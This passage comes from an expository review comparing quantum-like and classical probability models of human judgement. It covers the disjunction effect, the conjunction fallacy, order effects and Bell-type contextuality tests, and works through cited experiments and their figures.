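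The quantum-like model can produce that gap, but Wang and Busemeyer chose its constraints to match the pattern they had seen. The model gives no interference when the payoffs for attacking good and bad guys are equal and opposite, so they required equal and opposite values for the usually good faces and unequal ones for the usually bad faces. Each model had five adjustable parameters. The Markov model fitted the second experiment better, with a typical error of 0.024 against 0.061 for the quantum-like model. With the same parameter values, the quantum-like model predicted the third experiment slightly better (0.058 against 0.068). The two models did about equally well when Wang and Busemeyer fitted them to all the data at once.

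### Repeating the gamble

The gamble result has been hard to repeat. In 2001 Kühberger and colleagues tested it with the original stakes, with lower stakes, with the same people in all three conditions, and with real money, and found no significant effect in any version. In 2007 Lambdin and Burdsal argued that those results might be significant if the analysis included only people who accepted the second gamble after both a win and a loss.

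The largest study here is *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020). The analysis covers the 822 people who passed two hidden attention checks, out of 1,119 who gave complete answers online. The stakes were imaginary and ranged from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200. One group of 407 answered a block of gambles with known outcomes and then a block with unknown outcomes, while the other 415 answered the blocks in the opposite order. A smaller experiment before this one mixed all the conditions at random.

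The rates in the last five rows of this table are sums of the published shares of each pattern of answers. The rates for Broekaert and colleagues are for the original stakes of $200 and $100.

| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% |
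| Kühberger and colleagues, same people | 35 | 80% | 38% | 43% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, mixed order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% |

In Lambdin and Burdsal's data, people gambled less often when the result was unknown than after a win or a loss, but the difference from the rate after a loss is only about four people. In the two large groups, the effect is either absent or reversed. When the games with unknown results came first, people accepted them more often than games after a win or a loss. Across all stakes, this reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 compared with the rate after a loss). People also gambled more after a loss than after a win, whereas the earlier experiments found the opposite.

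Broekaert and colleagues then divided people by their attitude to risk, using ten single games with no earlier result that everyone had also been offered. Among the 393 people who accepted all ten, the less cautious group, neither effect was significant. The other 429 produced most of the pattern. They accepted games with an unknown earlier result more often than games with either kind of known result if the unknown block came first, and slightly less often if it came second. This second difference, the original disjunction effect, had a p-value of 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for tied scores.

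So the direction of the gap depended on what people had done a few minutes earlier. Broekaert and colleagues speculate that cautious people who have just imagined a string of losses carry that experience into the next block. At the original stakes, block order also changed the answers about known results. The rate after a loss fell from 73% to 65% when the games with known results came second, a larger change than in the rate for unknown results. This ordinary order effect is enough to move the unknown rate from inside the range to outside it.

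Prospect theory also fits this experiment poorly. It predicts that people gamble more as the stakes rise, but they gambled less. It can't account for both a drop and a rise in the rate of gambling when the outcome is unknown.

### Three models of the same gambles

Broekaert and colleagues compared three models of these choices. Each model used nine adjustable parameters to fit 30 rates in each of the two risk groups.

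- The heuristic model turns the stakes directly into a chance of accepting, with separate weights for each block.
- The Markov model moves probability between four states (won or lost, accept or refuse) while the person decides.
- The quantum-like model moves amplitudes between the same four states. For people who have already seen the known results, it adds an adjustable phase between "won" and "lost".

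The statistic G measures lack of fit and is zero for a perfect match. It was 123.2 for the heuristic model, 123.7 for the Markov model and 42.2 for the quantum-like model. If a model were true, sampling error would leave a G of roughly 42, which is 30 rates minus nine adjustable parameters, doubled because there were two groups. The quantum-like model therefore fits about as well as a true model would, and the other two clearly fail.

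This is strong evidence against those two classical models. Both treat the unknown case as a blend of the tendencies after a win and after a loss, so they have trouble producing a rate for it outside the range of the other two. A classical model in which not knowing itself attracts people or makes them uneasy would not have this restriction, but Broekaert and colleagues didn't test one. The phase that represents the first block's effect in the quantum-like model is also not fixed in advance, so the model would have fitted a carry-over in the other direction as well.

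### Why the sum rule still holds

Broekaert and colleagues explain that by "violation of the law of total probability" they mean a violation of a prediction derived from the law. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) argue in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* that the prediction doesn't follow from the law.

Their example needs only two kinds of people. Suppose that 100 people have these fixed preferences about the second game:

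| | Told they won | Told they lost | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 people | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Share who accept | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The acceptance rate is far lower when the result is unknown than after a known win or a known loss, yet nobody breaks the sure-thing principle, because nobody would accept in both known cases. The preferences are also reasonable. Someone in the first row might gain 1 unit of satisfaction by accepting after a win and lose 2 by accepting after a loss. If she accepted without knowing the result, she would lose half a unit on average, so she refuses.

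The sum rule holds whether or not the experimenter announces the results. If the experimenter announces them, half of those who won accept and half of those who lost accept, so the total rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the experimenter announces nothing, the coin has still landed one way or the other, but people can't react to the result. Nobody accepts, whether they won or lost, so the total rate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The rule appears to fail only if one combines the total from the second situation with the conditional rates from the first. Having won is a different event from having been told so, which makes this a special case of Dzhafarov and Kon's point about labelling answers by context.

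Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also work out what the sure-thing principle implies for group rates. Suppose 90% would accept after a win and 80% after a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would accept in both, and the principle requires all of them to accept when they don't know the outcome. In general, the acceptance rate when the outcome is unknown must be at least the sum of the two known-outcome rates minus 1, and at most their sum. They call this the disjunction law and prove that group rates that satisfy it cannot reveal a violation of the principle.

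The lower limit on the unknown rate is the sum of the two known rates minus 1. Tversky and Shafir's separate groups are well above it, with an unknown rate of 0.38 against a limit of 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.26. In the prisoner's dilemma the limit is 0.97 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.81, but people defected in only 63% of games when the other player's choice was unknown. If each choice expressed a settled preference, at least 18% of the choices would have to break the sure-thing principle. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore stronger evidence against rational choice than the separate groups' results, though it is still not evidence against the sum rule.

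For the gamble, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens accept the evidence from individuals, since 30 of the 98 people gave answers that contradict the principle. Broekaert and colleagues are more doubtful because they think people choose partly at random, so one set of three answers doesn't reveal a fixed preference. If everyone had a 64% chance of accepting each game, about 15% would accept twice and then refuse. Tversky and Shafir found 27%, so randomness can explain part of this pattern but probably not all.

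### Classical models of the effect

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* agrees with Gelastopoulos and Le Mens if the events in the sum rule are the opponent's actual moves. But it points out that the rule then gives no information about how people decide, so its own model treats the events as the player's expectations. The usual argument applies the rates of 97% and 84% to players who haven't been told the opponent's move. On this reading, it tacitly assumes that each of them is already certain of that move, one way or the other.

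The model drops this premise. Each player has an expectation between 0 and 1 that the opponent will defect, and players fall into groups according to its size. Suppose that 10% are sure of cooperation and defect at the rate of 84%, and 10% are sure of defection and defect at the rate of 97%. The observed 63% then fixes the rate q for the remaining 80%, who are unsure:

0.1 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.8 × q = 0.63, so q ≈ 0.56

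The sum rule holds, now with three terms. The paper proves that three groups can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, including any the quantum-like model generates, so fitting the three rates does not require interference.

Because the proof shows that the model can match any three rates, matching these three doesn't support it. Nobody measured the 56%, and the model doesn't explain why unsure players cooperate more than players who are certain of either move. An experimenter could ask players how likely they think defection is and then compare the groups. In the quantum-like account, asking might change the choice, because an unsure player has no settled expectation until asked. That account allows the ambiguity to exist within one person, whereas the classical model attributes it to differences between people.

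Xin and colleagues (2022) built another classical model, a Markov model in which the player's degree of uncertainty affects the decision. Moreira and Wichert (2018) reproduced the prisoner's dilemma rates using classical networks with hidden variables, but the networks became complicated, and no single simple network covered both the known and the unknown conditions.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exclude experiments in which people guess a category or outcome themselves, so the face experiments need separate treatment. Fisher, Houpt and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, offer a classical model for them. A processing tree divides a decision into steps, each with its own probability. In this model, a person first puts the face in a category, then keeps that category or switches to the other, and finally attacks or withdraws. The model assumes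 that she goes through the same steps silently when nobody asks for a category.

If people are equally likely to keep their verdict on every kind of trial, the tree gives no gap between judging and not judging. Fisher and colleagues therefore assume that people are surer of themselves when they have said that a usually bad face is good. They keep that verdict more often than they would have kept it silently, so they attack less. The gap is then

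share who say "good" × extra chance of keeping the verdict × difference between the two attack rates

In Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment, 24% of verdicts were "good". People who were told the category attacked 69% of bad guys and 40% of good guys, a difference of 0.29. After giving their own verdict of "bad", people attacked 61% of the time, which implies about 28% of them had switched to "good". If those who said "good" aloud never switched, the gap would be 0.24 × 0.28 × 0.29, or about 0.02. The observed gap was 0.04, and sampling error could account for the difference.

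The tree model's extra assumption came from the same data that the model explains. To compare the models' flexibility, Fisher and colleagues counted the patterns each can produce. Each of four comparisons can show a positive gap, a negative gap or none, so there are 81 possible patterns. The quantum-like model with Wang and Busemeyer's restrictions can produce 27 of them, the same 27 as the tree with its extra assumption. Without the restrictions, the quantum-like model can produce all 81. Of the two models that produce 27, the quantum-like model is somewhat less flexible because more of its settings lead to the same few patterns.

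The tree also needs a new attack probability for every payoff rate, so it could not have predicted the results of Wang and Busemeyer's third experiment from those of their second, as the quantum-like model did. Fisher and colleagues think the remaining challenge for classical models is to explain order effects and interference together. Separate classical models now exist for each effect, whereas the quantum-like models use similar mechanisms for both.

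## Probability ratings and the conjunction fallacy

In the experiments so far, people answered yes or no or chose an option, and each probability was the share of a group that gave a particular answer. Psychologists also ask people to state probabilities, either as numbers or by ranking statements from most to least likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known result of this kind in 1983. Participants read about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. About 85% judged it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller.

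Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "feminist and bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller". Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more probable the conjunction fallacy. When Morier and Borgida asked people in 1984 to rate the probability of statements about Linda, the average ratings were 26% for "bank teller", 36% for "feminist and bank teller", 60% for "feminist or bank teller" and 83% for "feminist". The last two ratings are also the wrong way round, since every feminist is a feminist or a bank teller.

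Some people might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and so make no mistake. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) notes that several experiments tried to prevent this reading and most still found the fallacy. The fallacy also appears in bets. In one experiment, people preferred to bet that the cigarette tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall, rather than only that teenage smoking would fall.

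By the sum rule, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is the probability that she is a feminist bank teller plus the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. People gave the first term 36%, more than the 26% they gave the total. In a typical experiment each person rates all the statements about Linda, so the objection that two groups were in different contexts is weaker here. These ratings violate the sum rule but don't refute it, because the rule doesn't imply that people's guesses are coherent probabilities.

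### Linda on two axes

In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) treat a person's rating of a statement as the squared length of a projection, as in the projective model. They assume that "feminist" and "bank teller" are incompatible, because few people have thought about the two together. They also assume, though quantum theory doesn't require it, that people judging a conjunction consider the more likely part first.

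Suppose Linda's story puts a person's arrow 24.4 degrees from the "feminist" axis, and the "bank teller" axis lies another 48.8 degrees beyond it. The rating for "feminist" is the squared cosine of 24.4 degrees, or 0.83. If the person accepts that Linda is a feminist, the arrow moves to that axis, and "bank teller" then gets the squared cosine of 48.8 degrees, or 0.43. The conjunction therefore gets 0.83 × 0.43 = 0.36. But someone who considers "bank teller" directly starts 73.2 degrees from the "bank teller" axis and rates it only 0.08. Busemeyer and colleagues explain the difference by saying that it is hard to imagine Linda as a bank teller, but easier to imagine a feminist who is one.

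To judge "feminist or bank teller", the person works out the chance that Linda is neither. "Not a bank teller" is the likelier part, so the person considers it first, with a probability of 0.92. "Not a feminist" then has a probability of 0.43, because the two pairs of axes are 48.8 degrees apart. The chance that Linda is neither is 0.92 × 0.43 = 0.40, so the chance that she is a feminist or a bank teller is 0.60.

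I chose the two angles to match two of Morier and Borgida's averages. The plane then gives the third correctly, but its rating for "bank teller" is much too low. A phase of 122 degrees between the routes through "feminist" and "not a feminist" would correct that (λ = −0.53), at some cost to the disjunction:

| Statement | Average rating | Plane | Plane with a phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
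| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The quantum model has two or three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only four ratings, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. The ranking of the ratings is better evidence. Busemeyer and colleagues prove that if people commit both the conjunction and disjunction fallacies, the model must predict a higher rating for "feminist or bank teller" than for "feminist and bank teller", whereas a model that takes a weighted average of the two parts, with adjustable weights, could predict either ranking.

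The account also predicts that a conjunction can never get a higher rating than its likelier part, and people rarely break this rule. It predicts that the fallacy will shrink when people rate the unlikely event first, because they can then start from that low rating. In a study by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, people who rated the unlikely event first gave it 0.14 and the conjunction 0.17, not a significant difference. Those who rated the conjunction first gave it 0.26 and the unlikely event 0.18.

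The evidence on conditional probability is mixed. In the quantum account, as in classical probability, "U given L" can't be less likely than "L and U". People's judgements followed this rule in a question about heart attacks in men over 50, where they rated the conditional 0.59 and the conjunction 0.30. But in a question about rain and temperature in Seattle, 150 people rated the conditional 0.47 and the conjunction 0.61. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that these people may have ignored the condition.

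The assumption of incompatibility is also easy to extend to new cases. The fallacy is almost as strong when the two parts concern different people, as in "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz for a hobby". Busemeyer and colleagues say that these questions are incompatible too, because the judge knows nothing about how often the two things occur together. In physics, however, measurements on two separate systems are always compatible. If this kind of ignorance is enough to make two questions incompatible, the assumption rules out very little. It does fit the finding that the fallacy disappears when people directly experience how often two events occur together.

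### Evidence heard in different orders

The same approach covers people who revise a rating as evidence arrives. Jennifer Trueblood and Busemeyer gave 291 students short descriptions of fictional crimes and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The students rated guilt before any evidence (0.46 on average), after hearing one side, and again after hearing the other. Each side's evidence was either weak or strong. The final ratings were:

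| Evidence | Prosecution first | Defence first |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Weak prosecution, strong defence | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Strong prosecution, weak defence | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Both strong | 0.54 | 0.69 |

In every row, the side that spoke last had more influence, and all four differences were significant (p < 0.001). Doctors showed the same tendency in another study, in which 315 physicians judged how likely a patient was to have an infection. Their average estimate was 0.51 when the laboratory test came last and 0.59 when the history and physical examination came last.

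Strong prosecution evidence alone raised the average rated probability of guilt from 0.46 to 0.81, which in Bayesian terms multiplies the odds of guilt by about 4.9. Strong defence evidence alone lowered it to 0.28, which multiplies the odds by about 0.45. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given guilt or innocence, both together should give about 0.65 in either order. The students gave 0.54 in one order and 0.69 in the other. A Bayesian could say that they took the second lawyer's evidence as a reply to the first's, so that order was informative, but would still have to work out how much it should change the rating.

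In Trueblood and Busemeyer's quantum-like model, the juror sees the case from a neutral, a prosecution and a defence point of view, each with its own axes. Evidence projects the arrow representing the juror's beliefs onto the part of the space that agrees with it, and moving to the other lawyer's evidence means changing axes. The model's typical error on the 12 average ratings was 0.022, against 0.077 for a model in which people average each new piece of evidence with their previous belief. Both models had four adjustable parameters. The averaging model produced an order effect, but the effect was too large when both sides had strong cases (0.32 instead of 0.15). These results favour the quantum-like model over one rival, but the comparison doesn't test classical models that treat later evidence differently.

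### Does Linda produce an order effect?

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested whether the quantum-like explanation of the fallacy holds when people answer the two questions one after the other. If "feminist" and "bank teller" were compatible, "bank teller" would cover two of the model's four axes and "feminist bank teller" only one, so the conjunction could never get the higher rating. The explanation therefore requires the questions to be incompatible, which means that the order in which they are asked should affect the answers.

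More exactly, the chance of saying yes to "feminist" and then yes to "bank teller" must exceed the chance of saying yes to "bank teller" when it comes first. In the plane with a phase, the chance of two yeses is 0.36 if "feminist" comes first and 0.11 if "bank teller" does.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues put yes/no questions about four stories to French students, in seven tasks: one set of two on paper with 496 students, one set of four on computers with 302 paid students, and Linda alone on computers with 354. Besides Linda and Bill, the stories concerned Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey (is he over 55, and has he had a heart attack?), and K., a Russian woman (does she live in New York, and is she an interpreter?). Here are the answers of the 354 students:

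| | Bank teller first (167) | Feminist first (187) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 7 (4%) | 5 (3%) |
| Feminist only | 86 (51%) | 57 (30%) |
| Bank teller only | 6 (4%) | 8 (4%) |
| Neither | 68 (41%) | 117 (63%) |

Question order had a large effect on answers about "feminist", with 56% saying yes when it came second and 33% when it came first. But the quantum-like account requires a different effect. More people would have to say yes to both questions when "feminist" comes first than say yes to "bank teller" when that comes first, but fewer did (3% against 8%). In the paid version of the task, 4 of 147 students said yes to both and 2 of 155 said yes to "bank teller" when it came first, which is too few yes answers to support a conclusion.

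The 354 students' answers also violated the QQ equality, which most opinion surveys satisfy. The students gave different answers to the two questions 55% of the time in one order and 35% in the other. For K. and the paid version of Mr F., Boyer-Kassem and colleagues used a test designed to show that an effect is small, and concluded that any order effect was under 10 percentage points. They count these three of the seven tasks as refutations. All seven failed the reciprocity test that they had applied to surveys.

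One weakness is that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the fallacy and didn't measure it in these students. Another is that a yes/no answer differs from a rating. Someone who puts the chance that Linda is a bank teller at 26% will probably answer no, so the share of people who say yes can be far below the average rating. But defending the quantum-like model in this way also weakens it, because the model uses the same squared length for ratings and yes/no answers.

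The paid students also answered questions about K., Mr F., Bill and Linda in that order, so earlier stories could have influenced later ones. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that the models treat questions about different stories as compatible. Busemeyer and colleagues, however, call "Linda is a feminist" and "Bill plays jazz" incompatible. The problem affects only the result for Mr F., because K. came first and the 354 students saw only one story.

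Yearsley and Trueblood (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion with judgements about the US presidential primaries. They tested for order effects and conjunction fallacies in the same study and found that the two occurred together. Their data also satisfied two constraints that follow from quantum theory without adjustable parameters. The study removes one weakness of the French experiments and suggests that the account may work for some topics and not others, although the fallacy itself occurs across nearly all of them.

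### Errors in reading memory

Fintan Costello, a computer scientist, and Paul Watts, a mathematical physicist, offer a classical explanation. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. If p is the true share, a fraction 1 − d of the real cases count correctly, and a fraction d of the others count by mistake. The average estimate is therefore

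p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

For example, let d be 0.25 and suppose that 10 of 100 remembered days were icy. On average, the person counts 7.5 of those 10 days as icy, plus 22.5 of the other 90, so the average estimate is 30%. If 8 days were both icy and windy, the average estimate for the conjunction is 29%. The two averages are so close that random variation will often put the conjunction higher. The noise pulls every estimate towards 50%, which also explains why people tend to overrate rare events and underrate common ones.

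This version has difficulty explaining the Linda results. If the noise is the same for every statement, the average rating for a conjunction can't exceed the average for either part, and people should judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller" at most about half the time. People chose it about 85% of the time and rated it 10 points higher on average. Costello and Watts allow for more noise in complex statements, which give more opportunities for error, but the increase would have to be large. If people misread single statements 10% of the time, they would have to misread the conjunction at least 27% of the time and the disjunction at least 38% of the time to produce Morier and Borgida's averages.

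### Sums that should cancel the noise

Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from combining several estimates. In classical probability, the chance of A plus the chance of B equals the chance of "A and B" plus the chance of "A or B". Each estimate contributes one d, so when one sum is subtracted from the other, the noise should cancel on average. In other combinations, one or two d's are left over.

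They asked people for the chance of various kinds of weather on a random day in Ireland. In the first experiment, 83 people rated 12 pairs, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The conjunction fallacy occurred in 49% of cases, but the combination that should cancel averaged 0.007, almost exactly zero. In the second, 66 students rated nine pairs. The table shows their averages, next to what the quantum-like model gives for Linda in the plane with a phase, with A as "feminist" and B as "bank teller":

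| Combination of estimates | Noise model | Weather ratings | Quantum-like model, Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A | d | 0.27 | 0 |
| (A and B) + (B and not A) − B | d | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | d | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 2d | 0.49 | 0.30 |

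Under classical probability, all six should be zero. The four combinations that should equal d under the noise model came out nearly equal, and the one that should equal 2d was about twice as large. The model's predictions for these values are fixed once d is set. The first row is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Its average in the second experiment was −0.039, and another combination that should be zero averaged 0.038. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got almost exactly zero, but with 594 values each, neither average looks like chance. Both deviations are small compared with 0.25.

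In *A test of two models of probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) used the second experiment's ratings to compare the noise model with the quantum-like one. They argue that if a person always considers A and B in the same order, the quantum-like model must give zero for the last combination and for at least two of the four above it. The average ratings were positive for all five combinations and all nine pairs of events, and the lowest was 0.11.

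But this test leaves out the rule that people consider the likelier event first. Costello and Watts set the rule aside because a person would have to judge both events before knowing which to consider first. With the rule, the order can change from one conjunction to another, which is why the last row for Linda is 0.30 rather than zero. Costello and Watts also judged incompatibility by whether "cold and sunny" got a different rating from "sunny and cold", but in the quantum-like account, word order doesn't determine the order in which people consider the events.

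The rule only partly solves the model's problem. Let L be the likelier event and U the other. If L is also at least as likely as "not U", a person considers L first in both "L and U" and "L and not U", and the two ratings must add up to the rating for L. Otherwise, "not U" comes first in "L and not U" and in the judgement of "neither", and the corresponding combination with "L or U" must be zero. So for each person and each pair of events, one of the four combinations is zero. Averaging could hide this if the zero combination differs between people, but it would then be surprising for the four averages to be so nearly equal. The natural fix would be to add noise to the quantum-like model.

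### Can noise explain the QQ equality?

The quantum-like model's main success is the QQ equality, so Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, extended the noise model to cover it. They assume that remembered cases which a person has just counted as B are more active in memory, and so more likely to be among those she draws when she judges A. With s for the strength of this priming, the rate of yes to A after B is

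rate of A alone + s(1 − 2d)² × [p(A and B) − p(A)p(B)]

From this they derive order effects that satisfy the equality exactly.

The term added to A's rate is unchanged if A and B trade places. The model therefore shifts the rate of yes answers to each question by the same amount and in the same direction when that question comes second. But in the Clinton and Gore poll, Clinton's rate rose when he was asked about second, and Gore's fell. Letting people differ in their memories doesn't help, because the two shifts are equal for each person and so for the average. The derivation also multiplies the two rates to get the chance of two yeses. When Clinton came first, that would give 36%, whereas 49% said yes to both. Differences between people could explain this mismatch. So the priming model shows that a classical process can produce both order effects and the equality, but it doesn't explain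 the poll that made the equality famous.

### Two samplers

Newer models on both sides add a stage that turns an inner probability into a stated number. In the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, a person imagines a few cases and corrects for the small sample. If an event turns up in S of N imagined cases, she answers

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects how strongly she expected middling probabilities beforehand. With ten cases and β = 1, an event that never turns up still gets 1/12, or about 8%. On average this gives the same straight line as the noise model, with d equal to β / (N + 2β), so the simple weather ratings can't separate them. They differ on conditional probabilities, and in their interpretation. Zhu and colleagues treat the pull towards 50% as a sensible correction, while Costello and Watts treat it as the result of error.

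Huang and colleagues developed the Quantum Sequential Sampler as a rival to the Bayesian Sampler. It combines classical and quantum-like rules to model people's internal probabilities, then uses a random process that gathers support step by step to produce the stated number. They compared the two models on a new experiment with a wide range of judgements, which gave one of the largest data sets on probabilistic reasoning so far. They conclude that their model is more accurate. They were surprised to find that people systematically overestimated probabilities. The noise in Costello and Watts's model would not produce a general overestimate, because it raises low ratings and lowers high ones.

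Quantum theory can easily combine the two kinds of probability, because its rules reduce to the classical ones for compatible questions. Huang and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both kinds of reasoning, so a better fit for the combined model is not evidence that people's judgements are quantum-like throughout. The two samplers also differ in how they produce a response, so a better fit could come from that difference or from the incompatible questions. Comparing the Quantum Sequential Sampler with a version that differs only in making every question compatible would measure what incompatible questions contribute.

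### Betting on quantum-like ratings

People whose ratings for Linda break the classical rules can lose money whatever happens, like the person who bet both for and against the same claim. Suppose a bettor's ratings match Morier and Borgida's averages. She will pay $36 for a ticket that returns $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. She will also sell, for $26, a ticket on which she must pay $100 if Linda is a bank teller. These two trades leave her $10 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two $100 payments cancel, and if Linda is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays, so the bettor loses $10 in both cases. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor loses $110.

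Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that quantum theory, like classical probability, protects a reasoner from sure losses. They cite a 2017 proof by Pothos and colleagues, which treats each context as having its own classical probability space. Within one context, a quantum-like reasoner is safe because her probabilities for the possible answers to a question always add up to 1. "Bank teller" judged directly and "bank teller" judged after "feminist" belong to different contexts, so on this view they are different events and the prices she sets for them don't conflict.

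Dzhafarov and Kon defend classical probability in the same way, by labelling each answer with its context. This works for bets on what a person will say, since her answer may depend on what she considered first. It doesn't work for the two tickets, because both depend on Linda's job, which doesn't change with the order in which anyone thinks about it. The people who preferred to bet on a higher cigarette tax and less teenage smoking were also betting on public facts.

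Busemeyer and colleagues agree that everyone should use classical probability for dice and for balls in urns. They suggest that for complicated questions, people may give up some accuracy for a simpler representation. In their toy example, treating five features of Linda as compatible takes 64 dimensions, while treating her politics and her job as incompatible takes only eight.

Costello and Watts argue that people count cases as probability theory requires, and that the errors come from memory. A bookmaker could still profit from those errors. If d, the chance of misreading a remembered case, is 0.25, someone judging three equally likely outcomes, one of which must happen, gives each of them 42% on average. She would pay $125 for three tickets, one on each outcome, that are certain to return $100 in total.

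## Tests meant to rule out ordinary influence between questions

Sean Tull and Masanao Ozawa prove in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that a classical model can reproduce any data from questions asked in sequence if answering can change the person's state. An order effect, an interference term or agreement with the QQ equality therefore can't by itself show that classical models fail. Some researchers have looked for stronger evidence with tests that physicists use to rule out an ordinary influence of one measurement on another.

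### A classical machine for the Clinton and Gore poll

For two yes/no questions, the classical model needs only three states: "not asked yet", "yes" and "no". Each question moves the person to "yes" or "no", and she gives that answer. Her chance of moving to "yes" depends on the question and on her current state. For the Clinton and Gore poll, the chances are:

| Current state | Chance of yes to Clinton | Chance of yes to Gore |
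|---|---|---|
| Not asked yet | 53.5% | 76.2% |
| Last answer was yes | 73.9% | 91.6% |
| Last answer was no | 10.7% | 38.0% |

When the Clinton question comes first, 53.5% say yes to him and 91.6% of those also say yes to Gore, so 49.0% say yes to both. When the Gore question comes first, 76.2% say yes to him and 73.9% of those also say yes to Clinton, so 56.3% say yes to both. Both results match the poll, and the calculation uses only ordinary probability.

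The table is certain to match the poll because its six probabilities are taken from the poll's six independent numbers. The same method works for longer sequences if the state records every question and answer so far. The only requirement is that people's answers don't depend on questions they haven't heard yet.

With this small machine, about a third of people would change their answer if asked the Clinton question again after the Gore question. Tull and Ozawa also give a nine-state version that stores the answer to each question separately, so everyone repeats their earlier answer. The classical approach can therefore fit either result of a repetition experiment.

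The poll does exclude a narrower class of classical models, which Tull and Ozawa call Bayesian. In these models, a person's state sets her chance of each answer, and answering leaves the state unchanged. The share who say yes to both questions is then the chance of yes to one multiplied by the chance of yes to the other, averaged over all states. This product is the same in either order, so the model can't produce both 49.0% in one order and 56.3% in the other.

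Most of the literature compares projective models, in which answering a question changes the state, with Bayesian models in which it doesn't. This difference gives the quantum-like models an advantage in the comparison. Tull and Ozawa still see value in quantum-like models that explain many data with few adjustable parameters, which their own general-purpose model doesn't do.

### Bell inequalities

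To exclude classical models of every kind, Tull and Ozawa would turn from successive answers to joint ones. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on what classical models can predict for pairs of separate measurements. A later version uses four questions, A and A′ about one thing and B and B′ about another. Each person answers one question from each pair, so there are four groups. For each group, let E be the share who give the same answer to both questions minus the share who give different answers. Then calculate

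S = E(A,B) + E(A′,B) + E(A′,B′) − E(A,B′)

Suppose that everyone has a settled answer to all four questions, whichever two she gets. Write a, a′, b and b′ for her answers, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Her contribution to S is

ab + a′b + a′b′ − ab′ = b(a + a′) + b′(a′ − a)

If a and a′ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they differ, the first bracket is zero. Either way the contribution is 2 or −2, so the average S lies between −2 and 2. The limit also holds if people answer partly at random, as long as the answer to A doesn't depend on which question accompanies it.

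Quantum theory allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, for two entangled particles, whose joint state can't be split into a separate state for each. Physicists have observed violations of the classical limit. They can place the particles far apart and measure them at the same moment, so the choice of measurement on one has no time to affect the other. The share of "yes" results for A is then the same with B as with B′, a condition called no-signalling.

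People's answers rarely meet this condition. Diederik Aerts and colleagues asked 81 people to choose the animal and the sound that best fitted "The Animal Acts", and S was 2.42. But 86% chose "tiger" over "cat" when the sounds on offer were growling and whinnying, and only 23% did when they were snorting and meowing. Because tigers growl and cats meow, the sounds influenced the choice of animal in an ordinary way.

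### Subtracting the changes in answer rates

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed a test for data like these. *Contextuality Analysis of the Double Slit Experiment* (Dzhafarov and Kujala, 2018) explains the theory behind it, which labels each answer with its context and then measures how closely the answers to one question in two contexts could agree. If 53.5% say yes in one context and 58.8% in the other, at least 5.3% of people would have to answer differently if everyone took part in both. The data have residual contextuality if the joint answers require more people to change their answers than the differences in rates do.

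For two questions in two orders, the rule takes a simple form. Suppose that the same people could answer in both orders, each starting afresh. Someone who gives matching answers in one order and different answers in the other must have changed exactly one of her answers. The share with different answers therefore can't change by more than the share who change their answer to A plus the share who change their answer to B. There is no residual contextuality if

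change in the share with different answers ≤ change in A's rate + change in B's rate

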